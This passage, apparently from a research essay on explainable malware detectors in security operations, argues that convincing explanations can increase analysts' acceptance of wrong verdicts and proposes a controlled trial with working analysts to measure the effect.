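Suppose a rule flags an email attachment, but a prototype network classifies the file as benign and shows a known installer as the nearest case, with a high similarity score. The file is actually ransomware, and the network matched traces of the compiler that both programs share. The analyst opens the two programs, sees that both unpack files and write them to disk, and closes the alert. Without the installer to look at, the analyst might have run the file in a sandbox.

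The comparison gave the analyst a similarity to confirm. Both programs do unpack files, but so does much ransomware, and the unpacking had nothing to do with the network's verdict. Confirming the similarity made the verdict seem better supported than the score alone did. Concepts can have the same effect. If a model flags a harmless backup tool and gives the concept "encrypts user files", an analyst who confirms this in the code may escalate the false alarm with more confidence than before.

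A hypothetical example with 100 alerts shows why such an effect is easy to miss. The detector is right about 80 and wrong about 20, and the analyst accepts or rejects each verdict.

| | Without explanation | With a persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | 8 | 15 |
| All verdicts accepted | 76 | 91 |
| Correct decisions by the analyst | 80 | 81 |

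The analyst now accepts almost twice as many of the detector's mistakes. If half of those mistakes are attacks, the analyst misses seven or eight attacks instead of four. A study would not show this if it measured only agreement, which would look like a large success, or only accuracy, which would improve slightly.

The general relation is simple. Let $p$ be the share of verdicts that are right, and let $a_R$ and $a_W$ be the shares of right and wrong verdicts that the analyst accepts. The explanation changes the analyst's accuracy by

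$$\Delta A = p\,\Delta a_R-(1-p)\,\Delta a_W$$

In the example, the change in accuracy is $0.8\times0.10-0.2\times0.35=0.01$. If the detector were right 95% of the time, the same changes in acceptance would raise accuracy by almost eight percentage points. With a better detector, explanations can therefore increase blind acceptance more and still raise average accuracy. The harm is then limited to the rare cases where the detector is wrong, which may be the ones that matter most in an SOC.

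Faithfulness alone doesn't solve this. A faithful explanation of a wrong verdict contains the bad reason, but the analyst still has to recognise it as bad, and few would do so with XSEC's time-to-live. A faithful but strange explanation can also make analysts reject right verdicts, which lowers $a_R$. An explanation helps if it lets analysts tell good reasons from bad ones, so that $a_R$ rises without an equal rise in $a_W$, or $a_W$ falls without an equal fall in $a_R$.

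Changing how the advice appears may help. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which delaying a recommendation reduced over-reliance, though the delay may lead experienced people to rely on the system too little. Their own interface showed evidence for and against each class without recommending one. A prototype display could do the same by showing the nearest malicious and nearest benign cases side by side, whatever the model's verdict.

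### A trial that would detect it

A trial of such explanations needs cases in which the model is wrong and the researchers know why. They could train a detector on data with a planted shortcut, such as a compiler used for most of the benign programs, and confirm by intervention that the detector relies on it. They would then know whether the explanation for each verdict named the real reason. Kim and colleagues used the same idea when they put misleading captions on pictures.

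The participants should be working analysts from several organisations. Each would judge 36 alerts, which would take less than an hour at the IBM experiment's average of 85 seconds per alert. The model's verdict would be right for 18 alerts and wrong for the other 18, which would consist of nine false alarms and nine missed attacks. The correct answers should come from a thorough investigation of each program rather than from earlier analysts' decisions.

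Every analyst would see a third of the alerts in each of three forms:

- the verdict and its score, without an explanation
- the verdict with a concept-based or prototype-based explanation that names what drove it
- the verdict with an explanation that looks just as good but has no connection to the detector, such as a convincing stored case that another expert picked

Random assignment would ensure that each alert appears in all three forms, but that each analyst sees it only once. Asking analysts for a decision before and after the explanation would be simpler, but committing to a first answer may itself make them more careful.

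The main results would be how often analysts accept right verdicts and how often they accept wrong ones, reported separately. The researchers would also record missed attacks, false alarms that analysts escalated, and the time each decision took. Analysts should rate trust and helpfulness at the end, so that the ratings can't influence their decisions.

The third form helps us interpret the results. If both explanations increase acceptance of wrong verdicts equally, analysts are responding to the presence of a plausible-looking reason rather than its content. If only the faithful explanation reduces that acceptance, its content helped them find the detector's mistakes. The sonographer study suggests that the faithful explanation might also do worse than the invented one on right verdicts when its reasons look strange to an expert.

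The trial would have to be larger than the existing ones. Detecting a rise in the acceptance of wrong verdicts from 40% to 55%, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, would take about 170 decisions on wrong verdicts in each form. Thirty analysts making six such decisions per form would provide 180. The IBM experiment had 72 trials in which justified suggestions were all wrong, and the ContextBuddy study had 26 decisions on uncertain alerts in each condition. Meeting the same statistical standards for missed attacks alone would take 57 analysts. Decisions by one person tend to resemble each other, so the numbers actually needed should be higher.

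Analysts who see wrong verdicts half the time will soon become suspicious, but in daily work they may see hundreds of correct ones in a row and stop checking. The first phase would therefore miss over-reliance that builds up slowly. A second phase could test for it by running for several weeks at a realistic error rate, with a few harmless test attacks hidden among ordinary alerts and a supervisor ready to step in.
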